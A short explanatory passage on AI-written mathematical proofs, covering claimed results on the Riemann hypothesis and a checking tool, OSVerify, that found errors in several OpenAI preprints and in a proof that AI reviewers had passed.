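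In another manuscript, OpenAI claims to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had obtained a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude, and 72news.ru cites a newspaper report that researchers have verified it. If that verification holds up, the weaker version is also true, even if OpenAI's proof is wrong.

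*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking tool, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived correction. In another case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro repaired a proof after OSVerify had found a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, both also made by OpenAI, found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof. These are selected cases, so they don't give a detection rate for either kind of reviewer, but they do suggest that an AI-written proof can be wrong in its details more often than in its conclusion.
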